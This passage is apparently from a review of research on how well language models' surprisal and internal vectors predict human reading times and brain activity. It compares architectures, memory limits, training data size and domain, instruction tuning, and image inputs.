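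López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies and concluded that the fit to brain activity tends to improve with model size and performance, despite the findings of Lin and colleagues. Many of these studies share the same potential flaw, so their number can't settle the question. The review also mentions that in the study by Antonello and colleagues, using wider vectors without improving the model's performance could make the fit worse, which counts against a simple advantage for wide vectors.

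### Attention heads as features

Gao and colleagues avoided wide vectors by using attention weights, with one feature for each attention head in a layer. Larger models still have more features, but the risk of overfitting is much lower, because each reader contributed more than 100 pairs of words for every feature of the largest model. Most of these pairs are less informative, however, because readers never look back from one word to the other.

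The results for individual models also suggest that the number of heads isn't the main cause. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer and GPT-2 Small has 12, yet GPT-2 XL had no clear advantage in predicting backward eye movements. The 30B LLaMA model has more heads than the 13B one but was not much better at predicting brain activity. Extra heads could still have a small effect, since they may capture real patterns in the text even without training. Researchers could test for this by using the same number of heads from every model, or by comparing each LLaMA model with an untrained version of itself.

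## How much does architecture matter?

Architecture usually matters less than size. Recurrent networks and transformers with similar parameter counts and the same training text predict human data about equally well, although a recurrent network's memory looks more like a person's. Weakening a transformer's memory improved its fit to reading times in some studies but not in others. No architecture comes close to predicting how much readers slow down when a sentence has misled them.

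### Two kinds of memory

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a single vector that summarizes everything so far:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, wₜ)

Here wₜ is the vector for the new word, hₜ₋₁ is the old summary, and f is a function the network learns in training. The summary has the same length after 500 words as after five, so the details of early words tend to fade as new ones are added. The LSTM and a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), also learn how much of the old summary to keep at each step.

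A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token in its context window. At each layer, an attention head computes one vector, the query (q), from the current token and another, the key (k), from each token up to that point. The better a token's key matches the query, the greater its attention weight:

weight(i, j) = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here i is the current position, j is the position of the other token, and d is the number of dimensions in each vector. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The formula itself doesn't favour nearby tokens, so a word from 500 tokens ago can get more weight than the previous word.

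People can't remember a text in that way. The psychologists Christiansen and Chater argue that the brain has to compress each word almost at once, before the next ones interfere with it, which sounds more like a recurrent network. But Merkx and Frank (2020), in *Human Sentence Processing*, point to cue-based retrieval theory, which sounds more like a transformer. In this theory, people fetch earlier words directly from memory based on how well they match a cue, much as a query picks out matching keys. Experiments are therefore needed to tell which architecture is more human-like.

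### Recurrent networks against transformers

Merkx and Frank trained GRUs and transformers on the same 85 million tokens of web text. The single-layer GRU had 9.7M parameters and the single-layer transformer had 9.6M. The researchers saved each network at ten points during training so that they could compare GRUs and transformers that predicted text equally well. The human data came from 54 people in a self-paced reading task, 35 in an eye-tracking study and 24 in an EEG study, all of whom read sentences from unpublished novels.

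By the end of training, two-layer transformers fitted self-paced reading times and the N400 better than the best GRUs, which had one layer. The two did equally well on gaze durations. In the self-paced data, the transformers' advantage came from the longer sentences, where access to distant words should help most. Long sentences can't explain the N400 result, though, because the EEG study used only the shorter ones. The transformers were also slightly larger than the GRUs because of their second layer.

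In *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021) investigated why transformers predict the N400 better. They used recordings from 44 people who read sentences with four kinds of ending, such as "It's hard to admit when one is" followed by "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". People rarely complete this sentence with "incorrect" or "lonely", but words like "incorrect", which are close in meaning to the expected word, produced a smaller N400 than words like "lonely". Surprisal from GPT-2 XL predicted this difference, but surprisal from the JRNN, a large LSTM, did not.

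The researchers suggest that a transformer can draw on each earlier word separately, so any of them can make a related word more likely. To test this, they measured how similar each final word's vector was to the average vector of the words before it. This similarity correlated with surprisal at −0.48 in GPT-2 and −0.20 in the JRNN. Adding it to the regression improved the JRNN's fit to the N400 but not GPT-2's, possibly because GPT-2's surprisal already reflected it. But GPT-2 XL is also larger than the JRNN and was trained on much more text, so these differences may not be due to architecture.

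Newer recurrent models allow a fairer test. In *Revenge of the Fallen?*, Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared five Pythia transformers with five Mamba and four RWKV models. The models had between about 130M and 3B parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. RWKV is a recurrent design that gives less weight to older tokens. Mamba learns to select what to keep in its fixed-size memory.

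On all six N400 datasets, the model with the best fit was recurrent, and Mamba usually did better than Pythia at the same size. Attention is therefore not necessary for predicting the N400 well, and the older recurrent networks may have done worse because they were weaker models. For eye movements, however, Pythia fitted go-past durations on the Dundee and Provo corpora better than Mamba did, and generally better than RWKV.

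Part of the reason is that the models differ in how well they predict text. Mamba has lower perplexity than Pythia at every size, and lower perplexity tends to improve the fit to the N400 and worsen the fit to natural reading. But RWKV fitted both eye-tracking corpora worse than Pythia did, even though it has higher perplexity at most sizes and a memory that fades with distance.

One set of reading times showed the same pattern as the N400 data. Models with lower perplexity better fitted self-paced reading times on Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences, which they wrote to vary how predictable a word is (p = 0.041 after correction for multiple tests). Larger models also tended to fit better, but not significantly after correction. This supports the suspicion that model size has opposite effects on the N400 and reading times partly because the sentences differ, and not only because brain responses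 differ from reading.

### Giving a transformer a worse memory

Researchers can also keep the transformer but restrict its use of context. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) deleted all but the last few words before calculating surprisal. They tested surprisal against gaze durations from the Dundee corpus and from a Japanese corpus, in which a "word" is a short phrase. The table gives ΔLL per word, multiplied by 1,000, when the models had the whole sentence so far and when they had only one preceding word. The researchers trained the last three models themselves, on about 4 million sentences in each language.

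| Model | English, whole sentence | English, one word | Japanese, whole sentence | Japanese, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.6 | 7.4 | – | – |
| GPT-2 Small | 6.9 | 7.6 | – | – |
| Transformer, 335M | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Transformer, 29M | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| LSTM, 27M | 7.4 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

Deleting context improved GPT-2 XL's fit by about a third, almost to GPT-2 Small's level, but hardly changed the fit of the smallest English models. This suggests that larger models fit worse partly because of how they use context. But a model with little context is also less confident in its predictions, and Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that spreading its probabilities more evenly might improve the fit in the same way.

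A gentler restriction is to make attention fade with distance. De Varda and Marelli (2024), in *Locally Biased Transformers Better Align with Human Reading Times*, gave nearby words extra weight and found that this generally improved the fit to human data. Clark, Oh and Schuler, in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024), used a method called ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which subtracts a penalty for distance from each match:

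weight(i, j) = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m × (i − j))

The slope m sets how fast a head's attention fades with distance, and it differs from head to head. Suppose three earlier tokens, at distances of 1, 2 and 5, match the query equally well and no other token matters. Each gets a weight of 33% without the penalty, but a slope of 0.5 changes the weights to 57%, 35% and 8%.

Clark and colleagues trained small transformers with about 27M parameters on roughly 2 billion tokens. They could not reproduce the improvement that de Varda and Marelli had reported, but building the ALiBi penalty into training did improve the fit to reading times. The mixture of slopes across attention heads may help because related words can be near each other or far apart. Heads whose attention faded slowly with distance tended to connect mentions of the same person or thing, while those whose attention faded quickly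 tended to connect words such as a verb and its object.

### Comparing the restrictions

Bu and colleagues tested whether such improvements hold up across different models and training texts. They trained transformers with two or four layers on text sets of 10 million, 100 million or 2 billion tokens. The two smaller sets approximate the language children are exposed to. In each of these six settings, they compared an ordinary transformer with several restricted ones, training each three times from different random starting weights.

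Two of the restrictions depend on distance. One is ALiBi, and the other is a window that lets each layer use only the latest 2, 3 or 5 tokens. Information can still travel further than the window because each layer builds on the output of the layer below.

The other two depend on what the words in between are. They correspond to the idea that people struggle to retrieve a word from memory because similar words interfere, and not simply because time has passed. The Forgetting Transformer adds a term to each match:

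weight(i, j) = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + the sum of log fₖ)

The sum covers every token k from position j + 1 through position i. The model calculates fₖ, a number between 0 and 1, from token k. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, so two later tokens with values of 0.9 and 0.2 would cut an earlier token's weight to 18% of its original value, before softmax rescales the weights.

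Stick-breaking attention instead hands out weight from the nearest token backwards:

weight(i, j) = gᵢⱼ × the product of (1 − gᵢₖ)

Here g measures how well a token matches the query, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the product covers the tokens k between j and i. If the nearest earlier token has a g of 0.6, it gets 60% of the weight, which leaves 40%. If the next one back has a g of 0.5, it gets half of that 40%, or 20% of the total. A distant word therefore gets little weight if the words in between match the query well.

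Bu and colleagues tested the models on six English corpora of reading times. No restriction significantly improved the fit in any of the six settings. ALiBi did better than the ordinary transformer in only two, both with four layers, and the windows made the fit significantly worse in all six. The restrictions based on intervening words looked more promising. One ranked first in five settings, and the Forgetting Transformer beat ALiBi in all six, but these differences were not significant either.

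The windows reduced fit, which seems to contradict Kuribayashi and colleagues' finding that deleting context improved it. Model size and training could explain the difference. Among Bu and colleagues' models, lower perplexity went with better fit (r = −0.92), so these models were still in the range where predicting text better also means predicting readers better. A restriction that makes such a model worse at predicting text is likely to reduce its fit. Kuribayashi and colleagues found the largest benefit in GPT-2 XL, which predicts many words too well, and almost none in small English models.

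Bu and colleagues also varied the strength of ALiBi and the forgetting term during training, to test the idea that children learn grammar well partly because their memory is limited at first. Starting with strong forgetting and gradually relaxing it produced the best scores on a test of grammar, but models with fixed restrictions fitted reading times better. A training schedule that imitates a child's development may therefore not produce the best model of an adult reader.

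### How much context do readers use?

Kajikawa and colleagues found that longer context generally improves the fit to reading times, although very short context can also fit them well. They tested GPT-2 models with 28 context lengths, from 1 to 1,023 tokens. On most measures, the fit reached a small peak at about 2 to 4 tokens, fell, and then rose beyond about 20 tokens. It was usually highest with 500 to 1,000 tokens.

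The early peak was clearest for larger models and for first-fixation durations. It did not appear in the Maze task, which makes people keep the sentence in mind. Kuribayashi and colleagues could not have seen the later rise, because their models never had more context than the current sentence. Both studies are therefore consistent with a model that fits reading times well when given a few words of context, less well with a sentence, and best with a whole story.

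The rise is hard to explain under a strict n-gram account of reading, in which text hundreds of tokens back would not help the reader. Michaelov and Levy argue that reading times mostly reflect short word sequences, citing the benefits of shortened context and recency bias. The peak at 2 to 4 tokens fits their view. They also allow for some influence from wider context, so the disagreement is about how large that influence is.

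Kajikawa and colleagues suspected that long context helps because it contains earlier mentions of people and things. They replaced every person or thing mentioned repeatedly in the context with a pronoun, so that "He leered at the stranger" became "He leered at him". At the longest context, this reduced GPT-2 Small's ΔLL by 16.5% to 42.4%, depending on the dataset and measure. Replacing people or things mentioned only once changed about as many tokens but usually reduced ΔLL less.

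The two versions made no clear difference on Provo, whose passages average only 60 tokens. Both kinds of replacement produce text unlike anything in GPT-2's training data, so the percentages are rough estimates of how much these links matter.

Long context lowered surprisal most for proper names, but it did not reliably improve the fit to reading times on names. The fit improved most clearly on other words, including common nouns and verbs. This agrees with the earlier finding that large models predict names more easily than readers do.

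Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, limited how many things a model can retrieve, rather than how far back it can reach. They point out that GPT-2's many attention heads perform hundreds of memory retrievals at once, which is implausible for a person. Their recurrent network has a single attention head, which reproduced interference effects from both meaning and grammar that experiments had found in people. A model with very little retrieval capacity can therefore capture a particular kind of human difficulty, whether or not it predicts average reading times better.

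### Sentences that mislead the reader

Psycholinguists call a sentence like "the horse raced past the barn fell" a garden-path sentence, because it leads the reader towards the wrong analysis. Surprisal rises at the word that reveals the mistake, so language models predict that readers will slow down there, but the slowdown they predict is far smaller than the one seen in human readers.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, used self-paced reading data from 2,000 people who read sentences such as these:

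- The girl fed the lamb remained calm.
- The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm.

In the first sentence, readers tend to assume that the girl is feeding the lamb, until "remained" shows that somebody fed it to her. Readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on "remained" and the next two words in sentences of this type than in the clear versions. GPT-2's surprisal over the same words is only about 4 bits higher. Each bit adds about 2 milliseconds in ordinary sentences, so the model predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds. The same group had found a similar shortfall across many architectures, training methods and training texts.

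A possible reason is that a language model can keep more analyses of a sentence open than a person can. The probability of the next word is an average over the possible analyses, or parses:

p(word) = the sum over parses of p(word | parse) × p(parse)

Suppose the mistaken parse has a probability of 95% and gives "remained" a probability of 0.001, while the correct parse has a probability of 5% and gives it 0.2. The word's overall probability is then about 0.011, a surprisal of 6.5 bits. For a reader who had dropped the correct parse, the surprisal would be 10 bits, so keeping even an unlikely parse open makes the word much less surprising.

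Researchers can't easily control how many parses GPT-2 keeps at once, because it doesn't represent parses explicitly. Timkey and colleagues therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, which build parse trees as they predict words. They trained 20 of these networks and limited how many parses each could keep at once, from 1 to 1,000.

Networks that kept between 2 and 10 parses generally predicted the largest slowdowns, as the hypothesis suggests. Networks that kept only one parse predicted the smallest, because they often analysed even the clear sentences badly. But at every limit, the predicted slowdown was much smaller than the human one. It was still far too small when the researchers removed every correct parse by hand, so that the networks had only the mistaken reading when they reached "remained".

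Limiting the number of parses also worsened the fit to ordinary sentences. That fit improved up to about 25 parses and then levelled off, so no single limit would suit both kinds of sentence. Timkey and colleagues suggest that readers have to go back and repair their analysis, which takes time that surprisal does not measure. Their group's earlier eye-tracking study supports this. Surprisal could account for the slowdown when readers did not reread, but it greatly underestimated how often they reread. If repair is a separate process, modelling it will take more than a better architecture for predicting the next word.

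### Architecture beside size

*Revenge of the Fallen?* gives the most direct comparison of architecture and size, because its models were trained on the same text and come in similar sizes. Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen estimated both effects with a regression for each dataset. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations of fit across the 14 models, with signs reversed so that positive values mean a better fit. The last column shows the effect of raising log parameter count by one standard deviation, which for these models is roughly a threefold increase in size.

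| Human data | Mamba instead of Pythia | RWKV instead of Pythia | Threefold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| N400, Federmeier and colleagues (2007) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| N400, Wlotko and Federmeier (2012) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| N400, Hubbard and colleagues (2019) | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| N400, Szewczyk and Federmeier (2022) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| N400, Szewczyk and colleagues (2022) | 0.84 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
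| N400, Michaelov and colleagues (2024) | 0.17 | −0.42 | 0.23 |
| Brothers and Kuperberg, self-paced | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced | −0.47 | −0.16 | −0.94 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | −0.26 | −0.40 | −0.93 |
| Brown, self-paced | −0.34 | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| Dundee, go-past | −0.77 | −0.52 | −0.93 |
| Provo, go-past | −0.79 | −0.46 | −0.92 |

For each recurrent architecture, the difference from Pythia is smaller on nine of the 12 datasets than the effect of tripling a model's size. The largest Pythia model is 17 times the size of the smallest, so the difference in fit between them is larger still. On Dundee, it is about three times the difference between Pythia and Mamba. Size had a significant effect on eight datasets after correction for multiple tests. Only two of the 24 architectural differences were significant, and in both, Mamba fit eye movements worse than Pythia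 did. But the study compared so few models that it could easily have missed real differences.

Architecture also mattered less than size in the models that Kuribayashi and colleagues trained. With the whole sentence as context, the 27M LSTM and the 29M transformer differed by 0.3 in English and 0.1 in Japanese, on the scale in the earlier table. Enlarging the transformer from 29M to 335M lowered its score by 1.2 in English and 2.6 in Japanese.

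These comparisons cover models up to 3B parameters and use only surprisal. They don't show how architecture affects the fit between a model's internal vectors and brain activity. That fit varies with architecture even among untrained networks.

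## How much do the kind of training data and instruction tuning matter?

A model's training text affects how well it fits human data, even when the model's size stays the same. In the best-controlled test, adapting a model to a group of readers' field of study improved predictions of how long they spent rereading. Training on only as much text as a person encounters seems to be enough for a good fit to some brain scans, but probably not for the best fit to reading times. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, may bring the model's internal vectors slightly closer to brain activity, but it tends to make the model's surprisals fit reading times worse.

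### How much language people encounter

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of about 3 to 7 million words heard by a child each year. At that rate, a person hears 60 to 140 million words by the age of 20. Reading for an hour a day from the age of eight, at 240 words a minute, would bring the total to about 200 million for someone at the top of that range. The table shows how long it would take to hear as much text as some language models train on, counting each token as a word.

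| Amount of text | Tokens | Years at 7 million words a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia's best fit to reading times | 2 billion | 290 |
| GPT-2's training text | 15 billion | 2,100 |
| Pythia's training text | 300 billion | 43,000 |
| Llama 3's training text | 15 trillion | 2.1 million |

### The case for human-sized training

Wilcox and colleagues argue that this gap makes large models less useful for studying people, for two reasons. First, some linguists hold that children hear too little evidence to learn certain grammar rules from experience alone, so they must be born with a preference for the right ones. A neural network that learned the rules without such a preference would count against this view, but only if it was trained on no more examples than a child hears. Second, web text includes material that children never encounter. About 17% of Llama 3's training text is computer code,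 and large collections may contain linguistics textbooks that discuss the sentences used in tests.

Researchers use language models to test theories of reading, but the predictions of larger models diverge from people's. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this divergence to the combination of many parameters and a lot of training text. They recommend smaller models trained on less text.

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The first round, in 2023, drew 162 models. The winner, ELC-BERT, assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair 85% of the time on BLiMP, a standard test of English grammar. The 70B Llama 2 model scored 84% after training on about 20,000 times as much text.

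ELC-BERT's training was less human-like than the word limit suggests, because it went through its 100 million words over 450 times, or 45 billion words in total. When the organizers retrained it with 20 passes, it still scored 83%. A network can therefore learn a good deal of English grammar from a human-sized body of text. But the 2023 models often generated repetitive or nonsensical text, and the organizers did not test them on reading times. They based their advice about reading on the earlier comparisons of large and small models.

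In those comparisons, the best fit comes from training on less text than current models use but more than people encounter, since Pythia fits best at about two billion tokens. Bu and colleagues' small models, trained on 10 million to 2 billion tokens, fitted reading times better when they predicted text better. A likely reason is that networks learn less from each word than children do, so a network trained on as much text as a person encounters would still predict what comes next less well than that person.

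Models that learn better from a human-sized corpus do not necessarily fit human reading better either. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) trained transformers on the 10-million-word and 100-million-word BabyLM corpora and found that making their memory fade helped them learn language but worsened their predictions of reading times.

### BabyLM models and reading times

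The 2025 round did test reading. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe new tests of "human-likeness", one of which correlates a model's surprisals with reading times. The round also limited repetition. Models in the 100-million-word division could process at most a billion words in total, and those in the 10-million-word division at most 100 million. Participants submitted checkpoints from throughout training.

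Grammar scores rose as the models processed more words, but reading scores showed no strong relationship with the amount of training. The reading scores were very low, at under 0.1 where 1 would be a perfect match. The amount of text may still matter, because the submissions also differed in architecture and training method. Some had learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which is unlike reading from left to right.

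The overall human-likeness scores are no simpler. They combine reading tests with others, such as whether a model learns words in the same order as children.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| GPT-BERT, trained mainly on next-word prediction | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| Winner of the division's human-likeness award | 31.5 | 20.4 |

The GPT-2 row is the closest to a controlled comparison, since both models have the same design and made ten passes over their text. The model trained on the smaller corpus scored slightly higher. The larger GPT-BERT model had about four times as many parameters as the smaller one (120M against 31M), so its higher score could come from size, text or both. MoEP, the winner among models trained on 10 million words, did particularly well on the order of word learning, so its high score is weak evidence about reading.

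The challenge still tests how humanlike models are. The 2026 evaluation described in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) again includes self-paced reading and eye-tracking data, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) tests whether models' vectors predict fMRI responses.

### Brain activity after 100 million words

The evidence for training on a human-sized amount of text is better for brain scans. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, then used the models' vectors to predict the Pereira scans of people reading sentences. The model trained on 100 million words predicted the scans nearly as well as the best model did. The models shared a design, so the differences between them probably come from the amount of text.

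But the Pereira scans are a fairly easy test, because simple features such as sentence length and fixed word vectors account for most of what GPT-2 XL explains in them. A model may need little training to supply that information. The result might not hold for long stories, where following the plot matters more.

The finding also seems to conflict with AlKhamissi and colleagues' results, in which Pythia models did no better than untrained ones until they had been trained on about 128 million tokens. But Pythia uses such large batches that it updates its weights only about 60 times in 128 million tokens. The larger GPT-BERT model in the BabyLM challenge updated its weights 12,330 times using 100 million words, because it used smaller batches and repeated the text. A checkpoint early in a long training run is therefore a poor guide to what a model can learn from a small corpus.

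### Speech, web text and encyclopedias

Children learn mostly from conversation, while language models train mostly on writing. BabyLM's organizers tried to narrow this gap with a 100-million-word corpus that includes about 29 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Wikipedia's simplified English edition. Speech, transcribed or scripted, makes up about 56% of the total. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that researchers do not agree on what a realistic corpus would contain.

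Speech to children is not clearly better than Wikipedia for teaching language models grammar. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared models trained on each in English, French and German. They tested the models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and got inconsistent results. A different mixture of training data could be better for predicting adults' reading times, since adults have read a great deal as well as listened.

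Michaelov and Levy provide some evidence from n-gram surprisals computed on six large collections of written text. Surprisals from C4, a cleaned copy of a general web crawl, correlated with reading times better than C4's size would predict. Dolma, another large collection, showed a smaller advantage. Michaelov and Levy suggest that C4 may be closer to ordinary language than collections that add books and scientific articles or keep only web pages shared on sites such as Reddit. They used the same method for every collection, so the differences come from the text. But the collections differ in many ways, and they did not vary genre on its own.

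The genre of the test passages matters too. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Chinese models fitted reading times better on a novel but worse on encyclopedia-style articles. The next table gives each corpus's average reading times per word and its perplexity for a 0.5B Qwen model.

| Corpus | Perplexity | Gaze duration | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN (novel) | 60.9 | 221 ms | 282 ms |
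| HKP (news) | 46.6 | 222 ms | 290 ms |
| MECO (encyclopedia-style) | 31.5 | 249 ms | 359 ms |

The encyclopedia-style articles were the easiest for the model to predict but took people the longest to read. This suggests that part of the problem is the facts and technical terms the models have learned. A large model can learn such material from the web, while many readers see it for the first time in the experiment. In a novel, much of what comes next depends on invented events that are new to both the model and the reader.

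This remains a guess because it rests on only three corpora and three groups of readers, and because larger English models fit worse even on stories. A better test would be to train one copy of a model on fiction and another on encyclopedia articles, then compare them on both kinds of text.

### Matching the model to the reader

Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, tested the effect of a reader's knowledge more directly. They used eye-tracking data from 75 German students, 43 of biology and 32 of physics, who each read six biology and six physics passages from textbooks. Students read passages in their own subject faster, by about 11 milliseconds per word in first-pass time (gaze duration) and 81 in total time.

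The researchers further trained one copy of a German version of GPT-2 Small on about 10.6 million words of biology and another on about 6.5 million words of physics, with both sets of texts taken from Wikipedia and a popular-science website. They then assigned the two models' surprisals to readers in different ways. Matching by text meant using the biology model for every student reading a biology passage. Matching by reader meant using the biology model for biology students, whichever subject they were reading. The table gives the ΔLL for each way, summed over all the data.

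| Measure | General model | Matched to the text | Matched to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass time | 77.2 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Go-past time | 110.6 | 114.5 | 154.6 |
| Total time | 141.3 | 145.4 | 175.8 |

Training a model on the reader's subject clearly improved its fit to go-past and total time, both of which include rereading. Training it on the passage's subject helped much less, even though this made it better at predicting the passage. For a physics student reading about biology, the biology model's predictions reflect too much knowledge of the subject. This supports Oh and Linzen's argument that models fit readers badly when their training covers things the readers don't know.

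The comparison between matching models to readers and matching them to texts is well controlled, because both use the same two models and differ only in which students get which surprisals. The baseline also accounted for students reading faster, and slowing down less on technical terms, in their own subject. However, the researchers chose the amount of extra training that gave the best fit on the same data, which favours the adapted models over the general one. This probably doesn't explain why matching to readers worked better, since the fit of text-matched surprisals barely changed with the amount of training.

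Too much adaptation made the fit worse. With one training method, the physics model fitted best after only 256 steps, although its predictions of physics texts kept improving. The fit of general models also rises and then falls during training.

The two kinds of matching did about equally well for first-pass time. This is consistent with Michaelov and Levy's view that the eyes usually move on before a reader can make much use of wider knowledge. Students did spend less first-pass time on technical terms from their own subject, but they may have recognized these familiar words faster without predicting them.

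The same method could apply to readers' language backgrounds. Škrjanec and Demberg note that earlier studies of people reading English as a second language did not estimate surprisal separately for native and second-language readers. A model trained on the kind of English learners have encountered might predict their reading better than a larger general model.

### Word splitting

Tokenization, the way text is split into tokens, is also chosen before training. The usual method keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces. Škrjanec and Demberg cite evidence that a model gives a word a lower probability when it is split into several tokens than when it is a single token. Further training doesn't change the split, so a model trained on thousands of biology articles still processes a technical term in pieces, although a biology student knows it as one word.

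In English, how a model's input text is split seems to make little difference to how well the model predicts reading times. A 2023 comparison by Nair and Resnik found no significant overall difference between splitting words into meaningful parts, keeping them whole, and using the usual method.

Chinese is harder because it has no spaces between words. A model's token can contain two of the eye-tracking corpus's words, or the end of one and the start of the next. Zhu and colleagues merged such words into longer stretches before comparing them with surprisal. They couldn't reconstruct gaze durations for stretches of several words, so they left out 10% to 22% of the stretches in each corpus. The models in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* learn how to divide words during training instead of using a fixed split.

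### Instruction tuning

A base model has only been trained to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on requests paired with good responses, and often reward it for responses that people prefer. This changes the values of the weights but not their number or the width of the vectors, so a base model and its tuned version supply the same number of features. That makes them easier to compare than models of different sizes.

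Aw and colleagues (2024) compared 25 base and instruction-tuned models on three sets of brain recordings. Tuning improved the fit of the models' vectors to brain activity by 6% on average. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2024) found that tuned models' surprisals often predicted English reading times less well than base models' surprisals did.

The two studies used different measures, so they disagree less than they seem to. Aw and colleagues also tested reading times and found no improvement like the one for brain activity, so neither study suggests that tuning makes surprisal a better predictor of reading.

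Tuning could easily improve a model's vectors while making its surprisals less human-like. A base model's probabilities estimate how often a word would follow in ordinary text. A tuned model's probabilities also reflect which words would make a good answer, and they may be concentrated on fewer options. Suppose a base model gives two reasonable next words probabilities of 50% and 25%, and tuning changes these to 90% and 1%. The surprisal of the second word rises from 2 bits to 6.6, although people would read it no more slowly than before. The vectors in the middle layers might hardly have changed.

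The lack of a prompt doesn't explain the difference either. A tuned model might do badly on plain text because it was tuned to respond to requests, so Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin also tried giving the models instructions. Some prompts helped, such as asking the model to continue a sentence with simple grammar, but even with the best prompts, the large models fitted reading times worse than small base models with no prompt.

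The choice of models and measures matters more for the brain results. Gao, Huang and Li (2023), in *Impact of model size and fine-tuning techniques on LLMs’ resemblance*, found no significant benefit from tuning, but they used attention weights instead of vectors and tested only tuned versions of LLaMA. An average gain of 6% would raise a correlation of 0.30 to only about 0.32, a difference that is easy to miss in a study with few models.

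Even a reliable gain from instruction tuning might not come from learning to follow instructions. Tuned models have also trained on more text than their base models, much of it explanations and answers to factual questions. To separate the two effects, researchers can train another copy of the base model on the same responses without the requests.

In the 2025 BabyLM challenge, an instruction-tuned model called CLASS-IT won the human-likeness award for models trained on 100 million words, with a score of 20.4. The organizers' GPT-BERT model, which was not eligible for the award, scored 26.5 without instruction tuning. The two models differ in design as well as training, so these results don't show whether instruction tuning raised or lowered CLASS-IT's score.

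## Does adding images make predictions more human-like than adding parameters?

Adding images makes a model's judgements more human-like when people are also using what they see, but nobody has fairly compared this benefit with that of adding parameters. Given only text, vision-language models, which can process both images and text, match people slightly better than text-only models on some measures and no better on others. The most direct claim that size matters less than images comes from a study of film clips, but its main models differ in too many ways to support that claim.

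### Rating film clips

For *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* (2023), Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues collected judgements about 100 six-second clips from the films *The Prestige* and *The Usual Suspects*. Each clip ended just before a target word in the dialogue. Participants saw the word, then watched or heard the clip, and then rated from 0 to 100 how relevant the clip was for predicting the word. Of the 600 participants, 200 saw and heard the clips, 200 only heard them, and 200 watched them without sound. Webcams tracked the eyes of the two groups who watched.

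The researchers asked for ratings because people in a pilot study often failed to guess the next word. But a person who already knows the word is judging how well it suits a scene, which is not quite the same as expecting it.

They compared these ratings with scores from three main models, giving each one only the subtitles at first and then adding images from the clip. GPT-4 received instructions like the participants' and answered with a number. For the other two, they calculated the target word's probability among all the candidate words from the film. LLaMA-7B was trained only on text and received the images through an adapter, a component that converts them into a form LLaMA can use. *FLAVA* (2021) describes the third model, which was designed to handle text, images and pairs of the two.

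The next table gives each model's correlation with the ratings, divided by a human ceiling of 0.58. The ceiling is the average correlation between one participant's ratings and the mean of the other 199.

| Model | Subtitles only | Subtitles and images |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.21 | 0.27 |

All three models scored higher with images. FLAVA gives the cleanest comparison, because the same trained weights produced both of its scores. LLaMA's small gain is harder to interpret, because its adapter was also trained on instruction-following examples.

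The images did not make the models much better at predicting text in general. FLAVA's perplexity on the subtitles fell by 4% and LLaMA's by 5%, and neither change was statistically significant. A model can therefore come closer to people's judgements without clearly getting better at next-word prediction, as some of the brain studies also found.

The researchers chose clips in a way that made images likely to help. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to caption the frames, and then measured how similar the captions were to the target word. They took the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring scenes from each film, so half the clips contained images that CLIP had already linked to the word. This could favour models that process images as CLIP does, although LLaMA, whose adapter uses CLIP's image vectors, gained the least.

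The human data also changed between the two conditions. Kewenig and colleagues compared the text-only scores with ratings from people who only heard the clips, and the scores with images with those from people who saw and heard them. Matching the inputs this way is sensible, but if the listeners agreed less with one another than the viewers did, the text-only scores would be lower for that reason alone, and dividing every score by the same 0.58 would not correct for it.

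### What a score of 72% means

FLAVA's score of 72% is a ratio of correlations (0.42 divided by 0.58), although Kewenig and colleagues describe it as a share of the explainable variance. Squaring each model's ratio gives that share, which is about 52% for FLAVA, 46% for GPT-4 and 7% for LLaMA.

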